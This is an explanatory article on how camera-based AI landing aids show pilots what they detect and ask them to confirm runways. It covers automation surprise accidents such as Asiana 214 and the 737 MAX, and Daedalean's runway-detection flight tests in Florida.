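# Showing pilots what an AI vision system has detected, and asking them to confirm it

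## What does it mean to show a pilot what the machine has detected?

A perception system is software that turns camera images into statements about what is outside an aircraft and where it is, such as a runway two miles ahead or another aircraft to the left. Much of the research concerns landing. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets and benchmarks for that purpose, describes software that handles every step from finding the runway in the image to guiding the aircraft towards it. It describes landing by vision alone as technically feasible, though most of the work supporting that conclusion relies on proprietary data or a single simulator. Designers can send what the software finds to the autopilot, turn it into an instruction for the pilot, or mark it on the image and leave the pilot to judge it.

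*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), written for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a prototype by the Swiss company Daedalean that shows pilots what it has detected. In the design for pilot assistance, a cockpit screen shows the picture from a forward-facing camera on a light aircraft, and the software highlights every runway in view that is suitable for landing. Guidance starts only after the pilot selects a runway. The team planned a production version that would ask the pilot to confirm the target when several runways were in view.

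Showing pilots what the software has detected lets them check it for mistakes. On one test flight, the prototype briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which together looked like a runway with its two ends. A pilot can easily see the mistake when the picture shows a box drawn over a river. If the software only said "descend", the pilot could obey or refuse but would have nothing to judge the instruction by, because an instruction based on this error would sound like any other.

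### What the detector puts out

A perception system usually finds objects with a neural network, a program that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Each object the network reports is called a detection, and typically consists of a box (the pixel coordinates of a rectangle), a class such as "runway" or "aircraft", and a confidence score, commonly a number between 0 and 1. Networks for landing often output more than this. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, describes a single network that draws boxes around runways and their markings and also estimates the distance to the runway and how far the aircraft is from the approach path, sideways and vertically.

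The confidence score is easy to misread. Training raises it for images that resemble the labelled runways and lowers it for the rest, but does not guarantee that the score is calibrated, meaning that nine out of ten boxes with a score of 0.9 are runways. Some designers therefore add checks that do not depend on the score, and the screen shows only the boxes that pass. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that estimate the uncertainty of an output separately and discard outputs that are too uncertain. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a landing system with calibrated uncertainties and a test that rejects faulty outputs as the system runs.

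A detector can make two kinds of error. A false detection is a report of something that is not there, or that is not what the system says it is, like the river with its bridges. A missed detection is a real object that the system fails to report. In Daedalean's evening flight tests, FAA pilots could see a runway that the software did not find, though by the last landing the light was well outside the limits the company had set for the system. The software typically draws only boxes whose score clears a threshold, so raising the threshold removes some false detections but also some correct ones. The pilot can reject a false detection because it appears on the screen, but nothing on the screen shows that the system has missed an object.

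### How pilots find the runway now

Visual conditions are weather good enough to fly by looking out of the window. SKYbrary's *Visual Meteorological Conditions (VMC)* says that, under the international minima, a pilot at low altitude must stay clear of cloud, keep the surface in sight and have five kilometres of visibility. Daedalean designed its prototype for visual conditions in daytime only. This restriction matters because the interface marks what it detects with boxes, and a pilot who can see the ground can compare a box with the runway itself. A sensor that could see through fog would be more useful, but the pilot's check would be much less reliable because the runway would be hidden.

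When pilots cannot see the ground, they need guidance from instruments. The instrument landing system (ILS) uses radio antennas near the runway. One signal gives the aircraft its distance to the left or right of the runway's centreline. Another gives its height above or below the glide path ("glideslope" in the FAA's glossary), the line of descent to the runway, which usually slopes at about three degrees. In the cockpit, each deviation moves a needle or, nowadays, a pointer drawn on a screen. An ILS is expensive to install and maintain. According to Airbus Acubed, Airbus airliners use nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have the grade that allows a landing with no pilot input. A camera on the aircraft is attractive largely because it needs no equipment on the ground.

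In a go-around, the pilot abandons the approach, climbs away and usually tries again. This is the normal response when something about a landing looks wrong. In visual conditions, a pilot who rejects a box can also ignore the system and land by eye.

A head-up display is a transparent screen in the pilot's forward view, on which symbols appear to lie over the world outside. An overlay, meaning any box, outline or symbol that marks a detection, can go there or on a camera picture lower down on the instrument panel. On a head-up display the pilot sees the box against the runway itself, but on the panel the pilot sees it against the camera's picture of the runway, which can differ from the view outside. Balduzzi and colleagues note that their camera, with its fixed aperture and short exposure, made the scene look darker on the display than it did to the people on board.

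### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over a little or a lot at each stage. They also warned that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace part of it. For example, a pilot whose aircraft lands itself has to monitor the landing instead of flying it.

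| What the pilot gets | Furthest stage the machine reaches | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|
| A camera picture with no marks | Gathering information | Finds the runway, judges the approach, flies |
| A box around a runway | Analysing information | Judges the box, decides, flies |
| A needle showing deviation from the glide path | Analysing information | Decides on a correction and makes it |
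| A spoken "descend" | Choosing an action | Obeys or refuses, flies |
| An automatic landing | Carrying the action out | Watches, and takes over if necessary |

The box and the needle reach the same stage, but the box is easier to check because it lies on the thing it marks. The needle comes at the end of a longer calculation. In Daedalean's system, the software measures the runway's outline in the image, looks up the runway's width and slope in a database, works out the aircraft's position and smooths the result over time. A needle that reads slightly low looks the same whether the software measured the intended runway or the one parallel to it. In practice, the needle also works rather like a command, since a pilot trained on it will tend to correct towards it without much deliberation. The stage a machine reaches and how much evidence it shows the pilot are therefore separate design choices.

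The same kind of perception software can be used in almost any row of the table. Balduzzi and colleagues consider their runway finder both as an aid to a pilot and as part of an aircraft with no human in the loop. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, work through a hypothetical design in the bottom row. After touchdown, a neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers using those estimates. In one version a human can override the autopilot, and in another there is no human. They assume design assurance level A, the strictest of five grades (A to E) that set how rigorously engineers must develop a function, based on how bad its failure would be.

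The European regulator, EASA, uses a different scale, based on who decides. AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* reported in May 2024 that Level 1 covers AI that enhances human capabilities and Level 2 covers systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. EASA's paper classified Daedalean's landing aid as Level 1A.

The four stages are useful for sorting designs, but they may be a poor guide to how pilots will use those designs. Jamieson and Skraaning, agreeing with Kaber, write that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a gap between the models' predictions and real operations. If they are right, the table can't show that a box is safer than a spoken command, and testing that would take experiments with pilots.

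### Status, command and confirmation

A status display shows what the system has found and leaves the choice of action to the pilot, while a command display gives the pilot an instruction. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) used these terms for two versions of an aid that helped pilots deal with icing during simulated approaches. The boxed runway is a status display by the paper's definition, and so is the needle, with the reservation above. The spoken "descend" is a command display even though nothing appears on a screen.

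Confirmation is a rule that the system acts, or gives guidance, only after the pilot has accepted its proposal. A detection that the software presents for the pilot to accept or reject is a candidate. Designers can apply the rule to either kind of display, and both then look much the same, with a prompt and two buttons. A pilot in visual conditions can answer "Is this the runway?" by looking, but answering yes to "Descend now?" means agreeing with a decision, and the pilot needs the reasons for it, which the display may not give. A display can also show detections without asking for confirmation. For example, boxes around nearby aircraft could appear and disappear throughout the flight without the pilot pressing anything.

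Pressing the accept button is weak evidence that the pilot checked the detection, because a pilot who assumed the box was right without comparing it with the view would press the same button. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking other evidence.

### The claim to test

The argument for showing detections is that pilots who can see what the system has found will misunderstand it less and be surprised by it less often. An automation surprise here means that the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The claim has three parts: the pilot understands the system better, catches its errors, and still acts in time. Each part needs its own evidence, because a display could achieve one without the others.

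Understanding means knowing what the system is tracking and what it is likely to do next. An experimenter can measure it by freezing a simulator and asking the pilot. Daedalean's flights suggest how boxes on detected runways might help. On two approaches to an airport that the network had not seen in training, the software detected more than one runway, including a parallel one that came into view first. It never settled on the target runway and, with its uncertainty very high, gave no guidance. A needle alone would have shown the pilot that guidance was missing. Boxes on two runways would also have suggested why, but they would not have explained how the software chooses between runways.

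To find out whether pilots catch errors, an experimenter has to plant false detections and count how many the pilots reject, as well as how many correct ones they reject. Balduzzi and colleagues write that if the overlay looks right, the computed pose (the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway) must be right too, provided the database entry for the runway is correct. But a visual check can only catch errors large enough to see. Airbus Acubed points out that an error of 0.1 degrees is large for vertical guidance, because the glide-path signal extends only 0.7 degrees either way. On a three-degree path, 0.1 degrees comes to about three metres of height at one nautical mile from the point where the path meets the ground. By simple geometry, it makes the runway about three per cent taller or shorter in the picture. A pilot should easily see that a box is on a river, but I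 would not expect anyone flying an aircraft to notice that an outline is three per cent too tall.

The display is most likely to interfere with acting in time, because looking at evidence takes time. Under Daedalean's operating limits, guidance ran from 2 nautical miles before the runway to 0.3. That stretch lasts about 87 seconds at 70 knots, a plausible approach speed for a light aircraft, and about 44 seconds at an airliner's 140 knots. A pilot who is still comparing boxes during that stretch has less time to fly the approach, which choosing the runway earlier would avoid.

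*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a deliberately sparse screen for controllers, with planned trajectories, clearances ready to issue and conflict alerts with suggested resolutions. To avoid overloading the controller, the screen shows the reasoning behind a suggestion only on request. The proposal had not yet gone through trials with controllers, so it reflects a judgement about overload rather than a measurement. Measuring overload in the cockpit would require testing pilots while they fly an approach under time pressure. An experiment that lets pilots study each box at leisure can show that they understand it and spot its errors, but not that they would do so in the time available during an approach.

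## What is an automation surprise, and would seeing the system's evidence prevent it?

Pilots were misreading their autopilots decades before cockpits had neural networks, and the theory of automation surprise is based on that older equipment. It also applies to a display of detections, because a pilot may misunderstand other parts of an automated approach besides what the software has detected.

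Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, attribute these events to a combination of conditions. The automation is strong and silent, meaning that it can change the aircraft's path or speed without a new instruction from the crew and with little sign that it has done so. The crew does not fully understand how it works, especially in rare situations. Feedback is also weak, so a display may show the current setting in a few letters but not what will happen next. No single condition necessarily causes trouble. A pilot who knows the system thoroughly can predict a silent change, and good feedback can help him notice one he failed to predict.

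Many automation surprises involve modes, the settings that determine what the automation controls and what target it uses, such as "hold this altitude" or "hold this speed". Some modes change when a pilot presses a button. Others change automatically when the aircraft reaches a certain height or flight path, and a pilot who is looking elsewhere can easily miss the change.

Surprises are fairly common and mostly harmless. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated an average of about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases it reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, which roughly means that the aircraft ended up at a height, speed or attitude it should not have been at. If those cases are typical, this happens to a given pilot less than once every three years. However, a survey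 can only count surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, and some of the dangerous ones begin with a change that nobody notices.

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in an automation surprise, and the disagreement bears on whether more evidence would help. One model treats a surprise as an individual's failure to take in the available information. In the other, the sensemaking model, pilots interpret events as they unfold, and understanding is spread across the pilots and their instruments. A surprise is then the point at which the pilots' account of events stops fitting. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) compared the two in a field survey and found that the data fitted the sensemaking model well. If that model is right, putting another item on the screen may not correct a mistaken pilot, because he will interpret it in the light of what he already believes.

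### Melbourne, 2011

On the evening of 24 July 2011, a Thai Airways Boeing 777 from Bangkok was approaching Melbourne with the first officer flying. The approach used a radio beacon that gives direction but no glide path, so the flight computer calculated a descent path. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Operational non-compliance involving Boeing 777-3D7, HS-TKD* (2013) describes what happened next almost second by second. At about 3,300 feet, the autopilot switched automatically from a mode that held the selected speed to one that followed the calculated path. The path at that point was at 3,440 feet, above the aircraft, so the autopilot raised the nose to fly level until the descending path met it. Boeing had designed the system to work this way.

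The captain did not expect the nose to rise. He thought the vertical navigation function might have failed, and he was unsure whether it would work normally if he selected it again. He told the first officer to switch to a different mode, called flight level change, and continue descending. In that mode the autopilot adjusts the nose to hold a chosen speed, and the aircraft descends to whatever altitude the crew has set, even if that takes it below the minimum heights along the way. The crew later set 970 feet, the minimum for the last part of the approach, while the minimum was still 1,950 feet. Twelve kilometres from the runway the aircraft got down to 984 feet, compared with about 2,400 on a normal approach. The tower controller noticed and told the crew to go around, but they took about 50 seconds to select go-around thrust.

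To avoid the surprise, the captain needed to see that the calculated path was 140 feet above him and that the autopilot had levelled off to join it. The aircraft's altitude, one of the inputs to that calculation, would have helped him little without the path. A picture of what a camera had detected would have helped even less, because the aircraft had not yet turned onto its final approach and a forward-facing camera may not have had the runway in view.

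The captain said that he had never seen the aircraft do this before. The ATSB suggests that on his earlier approaches the aircraft may already have been on or above the path, in which case the nose would hardly have moved. The understanding of the system he had formed through practice was therefore right nearly all the time.

The surprise alone did no damage. If the crew had left the autopilot alone, the aircraft would have flown level for a while and then resumed its descent. The danger arose because the captain attributed the surprise to a fault and chose a mode because of that. Marking the runway on a screen might have helped later, when the aircraft was low, but a rain shower made the runway hard for him to see during the final turn, and a camera would probably have done no better in the same rain. Once lined up, he saw four red lights beside the runway, which meant the aircraft was far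 too low, and told the first officer to stop the descent.

### San Francisco, 2013

Asiana flight 214, also a 777, struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, in weather good enough for a visual approach. Three of the 291 passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was well above its glide path five nautical miles out. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, the same mode as at Melbourne. The altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft's, so the autopilot started to climb. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a mode called hold, in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot flying, the instructor beside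 him and the observer all failed to notice the change.

At 500 feet the speed had just come down to the correct 137 knots and was still falling. The thrust levers were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700 to stay on the glide path. According to slides the NTSB presented to its board, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots. AIN reported that a low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact and that the instructor advanced the throttles four seconds later. That was too late for the aircraft to climb away.

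This crew met two surprises. One was an unwanted climb, which the pilot flying saw and reacted to. The other was that the autothrottle did not control the speed, though he expected it to. The 777 had a feature that automatically engages the autothrottle to keep a minimum safe speed, but the Flight Safety Foundation notes that it was not available in hold mode.

The pilot had a clear view of the runway, and the lights beside it turned red as the aircraft sank. His display showed the airspeed and the mode. The investigator who led the inquiry's work on flight operations explains in HindSight (2014), an air-safety magazine, that the word HOLD appeared in green on a screen in front of each pilot. A box around the runway would have been accurate but would not have helped. A camera-based system that estimated the aircraft's height relative to the glide path would have repeated what the red lights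 already showed.

The missing piece was what HOLD meant for the speed. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, set out the steps by which a 777 pilot works out what is controlling the airspeed:

1. Read the autothrottle's mode in the strip of text at the top of the main flight display.
2. Decide whether that mode controls speed, since in some modes, hold among them, the autothrottle is engaged but does not.
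3. If it does not, read the mode that governs the nose.
4. Decide whether that mode controls speed.
5. Check that the autopilot is on, because otherwise the nose mode controls nothing.

On flight 214, only the pilot was controlling the speed. A display could have shown him this directly, so that he didn't have to work it out from abbreviations while flying an approach that was going wrong.

The NTSB listed the complexity of these systems, and Boeing's inadequate description of them, among the factors that contributed to the accident. For example, if the crew had switched off both flight directors, which draw steering cues for the pilots, at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling the speed. The NTSB found no mention of this in the 777's operating and training manuals. In a letter of recommendations, it asked the FAA to require Boeing to develop better training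 on the autothrottle's modes. Many pilots evidently learn such things on the job. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 2012 study in which 60 per cent of participating pilots said they had not felt comfortable with their understanding of the autoflight system until they had flown it in service for about three months.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Of these cases, the 737 MAX accidents are the best argument for showing pilots the system's evidence. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had pushed the nose down because of false information from a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down when the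 angle of attack is too high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the two readings differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run, and nothing in the cockpit displayed the difference. Boeing had intended a message, AOA DISAGREE, to appear on every 737 MAX in this situation, but the installed software produced it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had chosen not to enable.

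Just after lift-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall, but the other instruments showed that the aircraft was fairly level and fairly fast. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose back up each time. He then handed over to the first officer without describing the problem. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force but did not trim enough.

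Seeing the two sensor readings side by side would have shown this crew that one was wrong and explained why the control column was shaking, but not why the nose was pitching down. Neither Boeing's flight crew manuals nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, so the pilots had no reason to connect a faulty sensor with a moving stabiliser. They also had no procedure for dealing with a false angle-of-attack reading.

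The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta on its previous flight with the same fault and indications, and had landed safely. The two crews had the same displays but differed in what they knew beforehand. The earlier crew had talked to an engineer about the aircraft's recent problems before departure, which the KNKT thinks may have helped them identify the trouble quickly.

The missing message could also have prevented the accident through maintenance. The KNKT considers that the earlier crew would most likely have reported an AOA DISAGREE alert, and the maintenance procedure for that alert would have led engineers to the faulty sensor. Displayed evidence can also help someone on the ground who reads about it hours later and has time to think.

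In March 2019 MCAS again acted on a false reading from one sensor, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed. According to Flightradar24, Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors' readings itself and activates only if they agree. It also activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. This seems better than relying on pilots to compare the sensors, because a computer can easily compare two readings, while the Lion Air crew were dealing with a shaking column, conflicting airspeeds, a checklist they could not finish and eight heading changes from the controller.

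### What a box would leave unexplained

A pilot may be surprised by what the system has perceived, such as a false sensor reading or a river mistaken for a runway, by the mode the system is in, or by what it is set to do next. A box around a runway only helps with the first kind of surprise.

Suppose a camera-based system had flown the Melbourne approach with the runway in clear view. The software detects the correct runway, estimates that the aircraft is 140 feet below the path, and levels off, raising the nose. The captain looks at the box and sees that it is in the right place. He can now rule out that the software has detected the wrong thing, but he still doesn't know why the nose rose, and he could still conclude that some other part of the system has failed. The correct box might even make that conclusion seem more likely.

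The 737 MAX case, which was partly a problem of perception, also shows that seeing a false input helps a pilot much more if he knows which functions use it. A pilot who sees a box on the wrong runway may think it is only a display aid and not realise that the autopilot is about to turn towards that runway.

Mode surprises can happen in camera-based systems too. If the software stops giving guidance because its uncertainty has passed a limit, the mode has changed, but the boxes might stay on the screen. To make such changes clear, a designer would have to show not only detections but also whether guidance is active, which path the aircraft is following, where it will join that path, and whether anything other than the pilot is controlling the speed. Some of this could be simple to show on a camera picture. For example, a line from the aircraft to the point where it would meet the glide path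 would have answered the Melbourne captain's question. But pilots can still overlook something on the screen, as happened with the word HOLD.

### Experiments on noticing and understanding

Li and colleagues, at Cranfield University and elsewhere, tested a way to make mode changes harder to miss. The usual display highlights a new mode for 10 seconds in the strip of text, away from the speed, altitude and heading figures that pilots habitually scan. Their version also drew a green border around the figure that the active mode was controlling, following the design principle that related information should be close together.

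Twenty participants, with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched a recording of a simulated 777 approach to Gatwick once with each display. The researchers had added the borders with a video editor, so the two recordings were otherwise identical. Participants called out every 10-knot change in speed and every 100-foot change in altitude, which kept them busy. They also called out every change in the mode text. Pilots would be unlikely to anticipate these mode changes on such an approach.

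Participants called out 4.8 mode changes on average with the borders and 3.5 without them. The sequence in the paper contains six changes of text, so if each counted once, participants caught about 80 per cent with the borders and 58 per cent without. The lower figure is in line with a 2006 study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker, which Li and colleagues cite as finding that crews never visually verified almost 40 per cent of mode changes. Participants also rated the mental demand lower with the borders, at 51 on average against 58. The paper gives a p-value of 0.023 for the difference in callouts, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if the borders made no difference. This p-value looks like a mistake, because the reported test statistic (5.6, with 19 degrees of freedom) implies a probability far below 0.1 per cent.

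This small change produced a sizeable improvement in noticing mode changes. However, the participants knew that they had to watch for the changes, they were not flying, and the task emphasised spotting that the text had changed over understanding what the new mode did. The pilots of flight 214 failed to notice the change and also misunderstood the system. The borders might not have helped them much even with noticing, because a border marks a figure that the automation is controlling. In hold mode, the border around the airspeed would presumably have vanished, so the crew would have had to notice its absence. Li and colleagues write that a new display of this type could cause automation surprises of its own, and that this needs investigating before certification.

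Other research has focused on pilots' awareness. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Kramer and Busquets (2000) compared conventional and advanced displays for pilots watching an automatic landing (*Comparison of Pilots' Situational Awareness While Monitoring Autoland Approaches*). Young, Santiago-Espada and Barnes, also at Langley, used simulators to study ways of alerting crews to problems with the aircraft's energy, meaning its speed and height. They compared conventional speed cues, an enhanced airspeed indicator, a synthetic picture of the outside world with added cues, and an audible airspeed alert. This kind of awareness would have been valuable on flight 214, but it differs from understanding the automation. A pilot can know that the speed is falling and still be surprised that the autothrottle is letting it fall.

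Applying the Cranfield result to boxes around runways therefore assumes that what helps pilots notice a change also helps them understand it, and that what holds for modes also holds for detections. A direct test would have to stage the surprises, because at three per pilot per year, twenty pilots would report only about five in a month of ordinary flying, which is too few to compare two displays. In a simulator, an experimenter could have the software lock on to a parallel runway on some approaches, and on others have it track the right runway and then level off to join the path from below. Some pilots would see boxes and others only a guidance needle. After each event the experimenter would freeze the simulator and ask what the system was doing and why. If boxes help only with perception, the pilots who have them should do better on the parallel runway but no better on the level-off. On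 other runs the experimenter should let the approach continue and record what the pilots do next, because the danger at Melbourne came from how the crew responded to an automated manoeuvre that was itself harmless.

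## How does a camera-based landing system ask a pilot to pick out the runway?

Whether boxes help a pilot tell two parallel runways apart depends on when the boxes appear, what the pilot can do with them and what the software does next. Daedalean's Visual Landing System is a good example because Balduzzi and colleagues describe it in unusual detail, from the camera to the guidance needles, and flew it with FAA observers on board. The pilot's only decision is which runway to choose. The software does the rest, partly using database figures that the pilot cannot check by looking outside.

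### From camera picture to candidate

The camera takes six pictures a second, each with about 12 million pixels. A neural network puts a box around anything in the picture that it classifies as a runway. Before any box reaches the pilot's screen, a second program, the tracker, joins boxes from successive pictures into tracks, each of which should follow one object. The tracker predicts where each track's object will appear in the next picture, allowing for the camera's movement. A box close to a track's prediction joins that track, and a box far from every prediction starts a new one. The tracker drops a track that goes too many pictures without a box.

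A track becomes a candidate that the pilot can select once it has enough detections and a high enough confidence. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which the network misses a visible runway in 5 per cent of pictures and the tracker needs five detections in a row, so the average wait is 5.84 pictures, or about one second. The computer on their test aircraft could run the network only once every 1.4 seconds. At that rate, the same rule would take about eight seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 70 knots covers about 300 metres.

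Waiting for several detections removes errors that come and go. If the network mistakes a patch of field for a runway in one picture, it is unlikely to make four more mistakes in positions consistent with the first. But if an object really looks like a runway, the network will misidentify it in picture after picture, and the tracker will accept it. The false candidates that reach a pilot will therefore tend to be lookalikes, such as a straight stretch of road or the river with two bridges.

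The pilot uses the display's controls to pick a runway, but can choose only from the candidates that the software has found and highlighted. The crew can also set the runway in advance through the flight plan. The software is not designed to choose between left, centre and right parallel runways, so the pilot or another system has to make that choice.

The software then matches the chosen runway to an entry in an onboard database, which holds each runway's name, the coordinates of its two ends, its width and its slope. Guidance starts only after this match. The match also filters out roads far from any airport, because they have no entry in the database. Objects close to a real runway are harder to exclude, and the team requires the software not to mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway in use.

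### From the chosen runway to the glide path

Once the pilot has chosen, the software cuts the area around the runway out of the full picture, resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second neural network. This network has to supply enough information to work out the aircraft's pose. A pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so the network measures six things in the picture:

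- the horizontal and vertical position of the vanishing point, where the runway's two long sides would meet if they continued (two numbers)
- the angle between the left and right sides
- two further angles, called the inclination and the bisector angle, that describe how the runway lies in the picture
- the distance in pixels to the threshold, which is the end of the runway nearest the aircraft.

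Balduzzi and colleagues decided against locating the runway's four corners because trees can hide a corner, and a small error in a corner's position can cause a large error in the aircraft's computed height.

Software without machine learning then uses a fixed formula to turn the six numbers into a pose. It needs the runway's width from the database because a single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one further away. A filter smooths the result by combining each new estimate with a prediction of how a descending aircraft moves, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The software then corrects for the runway's slope and computes how far the aircraft is from the glide path, vertically and sideways.

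The test version showed this on a tablet. A yellow square marked where the software had found a runway in the picture, and blue lines traced the runway's edges. An indicator in the top left corner showed the two deviations, much as an ILS display does.

### What a well-fitting outline proves

The team bases its claim that a correct-looking overlay means a correct pose on the six numbers. These determine where the blue lines go and, with the runway's width, the pose, so a different pose would have produced different lines. If the lines lie along the real edges, the numbers must be correct, however the network arrived at them. This is attractive because the pilot can check the numbers without following the network's calculations, which nobody can easily do for a network with more than two million adjustable parameters.

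The claim is true of the outline but not of the box. Four numbers define a box and six define a pose, so many poses would produce the same box. A pilot who checks that the yellow square surrounds the right runway confirms which object the software is following, but not where the software places the aircraft. To check that, the pilot has to compare the blue lines with the runway's edges, which is slower and requires a larger image.

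Even with a perfect outline, the system needs the runway's correct dimensions from the database to work out how far away it is. An object's place in a camera picture depends only on how far it is to the side, or below, divided by how far it is ahead. If every distance grows by 10 per cent, these ratios don't change, so the picture stays the same. A runway 30 metres wide, seen from 1.5 nautical miles, looks exactly like one 33 metres wide and 10 per cent longer, seen from 1.65 nautical miles.

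Suppose an aircraft is 1.5 nautical miles from the threshold and 478 feet above it, on a 3-degree approach path. If someone has entered a runway width that is 10 per cent too large, the software places the aircraft 1.65 nautical miles out and 525 feet up. The blue lines still fit perfectly because the network has measured the picture correctly, and the error enters only when the software uses the width to calculate the aircraft's position.

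The pilot could follow the needle without harm, because height and distance are wrong in the same proportion and the angle is still 3 degrees. But anything that depends on height or distance alone will be wrong. When the display shows 200 feet, the aircraft is at about 182, and guidance that should stop 0.3 miles from the runway continues to 0.27. A mild version of this error occurred on one evening test approach, when the software slightly underestimated both distance and height while the angle stayed accurate. The team traced this to a slightly wrong runway width in the database, which was presumably too small because the estimates were too low.

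The outline would also look perfect if the software matched the runway to the wrong database entry. Vero Beach, one of the airports the team used, has two parallel runways, 12L (23 metres wide) and 12R (32 metres wide). If the software followed 12L but used the width of 12R, it would overstate the distance by 39 per cent, even though every entry in the database was correct. For simplicity, Balduzzi and colleagues assume a correct match in their account of the design.

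The other is a wrong slope in the database. The camera measures the aircraft's angle above the surface of the runway, so the software needs the slope to work out the angle above the horizontal. If the runway rises by 1 per cent and the database lists it as flat, the calculated angle is 0.57 degrees too high. The table shows each case for the same aircraft, with all angles measured from the threshold.

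| Error in the data | Distance shown (nautical miles) | Height shown (feet) | Angle shown (degrees) | Does the outline fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 478 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Width 10 per cent too large | 1.65 | 525 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 12L matched to the entry for 12R | 2.09 | 665 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Uphill slope of 1 per cent missing | 1.50 | 569 | 3.6 | Yes |

The missing slope is the most dangerous of these errors because it shifts the needle, making a pilot on the right path appear too high. If he descends until the needle is centred, he will be flying at about 2.4 degrees, and at 1.5 miles he will be about 91 feet too low. Looking out of the window may not reveal the error, since an uphill runway also makes pilots flying by eye feel too high.

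A designer could make some of these errors visible. Showing the runway's name beside the outline would help with a wrong match, provided the pilot notices the difference between an L and an R. The far end of the runway is a better check, because none of the six numbers depends on it. The database holds the coordinates of both ends, so the software could draw the far end where it should appear. In the Vero Beach example, the drawn runway would look about a third longer than the real one, which a pilot would almost certainly notice. With a width 10 per cent too large, a runway 1,200 metres long would look about 7 per cent too short, a difference that few pilots would notice but software could measure.

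Software could also compare the computed distance with GPS. In the width example, the two would differ by about 280 metres, far more than the 10-metre GPS error the team assumed in its tests. However, this check would not be available when GPS fails or someone is interfering with it, which is one of the situations the Visual Landing System is meant for. The check would work best when GPS is working normally, and airlines or private owners could use it then to find bad entries before they cause problems.

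The blue outline shows what the second network measured in a single picture, while the needle depends on the filter, which also uses earlier pictures and its own prediction. When the software loses the runway, the filter continues for a short time on prediction alone, so even a perfect last outline is no evidence that the needle is correct a few seconds later.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

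The team demonstrated the prototype on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. A pilot from Avidyne, an avionics company working with Daedalean, flew the aircraft, and two people from the FAA watched the tablet. The first flight left around midday in clear weather, and the second shortly after six in the evening. In addition to the approaches listed here, each flight ended with a landing at Melbourne, Florida.

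| Runway | Approaches | Earlier approaches used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10, midday | 4 | 25 | Tracked the runway, but lost it for a few seconds during deliberate sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L, midday | 4 | None | Gave guidance on two, and failed to lock on to the runway on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R, evening | 3 | None | Gave guidance on all three, despite strong glare |
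| Sebastian 23, evening | 7 | 2 | Started guidance later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out |

On the first approach, guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles from the runway, and the computed angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. At one mile, 0.3 degrees is about 32 feet of height. The team allowed for the same error in GPS, so the comparison could not have shown whether the software was much more accurate than that.

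The two failures at Vero Beach are the most relevant to the pilot's choice. In both, the parallel runway, 12R, came into view first and the software never settled on its target, 12L. Runway 12L is 1,068 metres long, and 12R is more than twice that. The software had no such trouble in the evening, when 12R was the target. This suggests that the software had more difficulty telling the two runways apart than recognising a runway it had not trained on, but the evidence is weak because there were so few approaches and the light was different.

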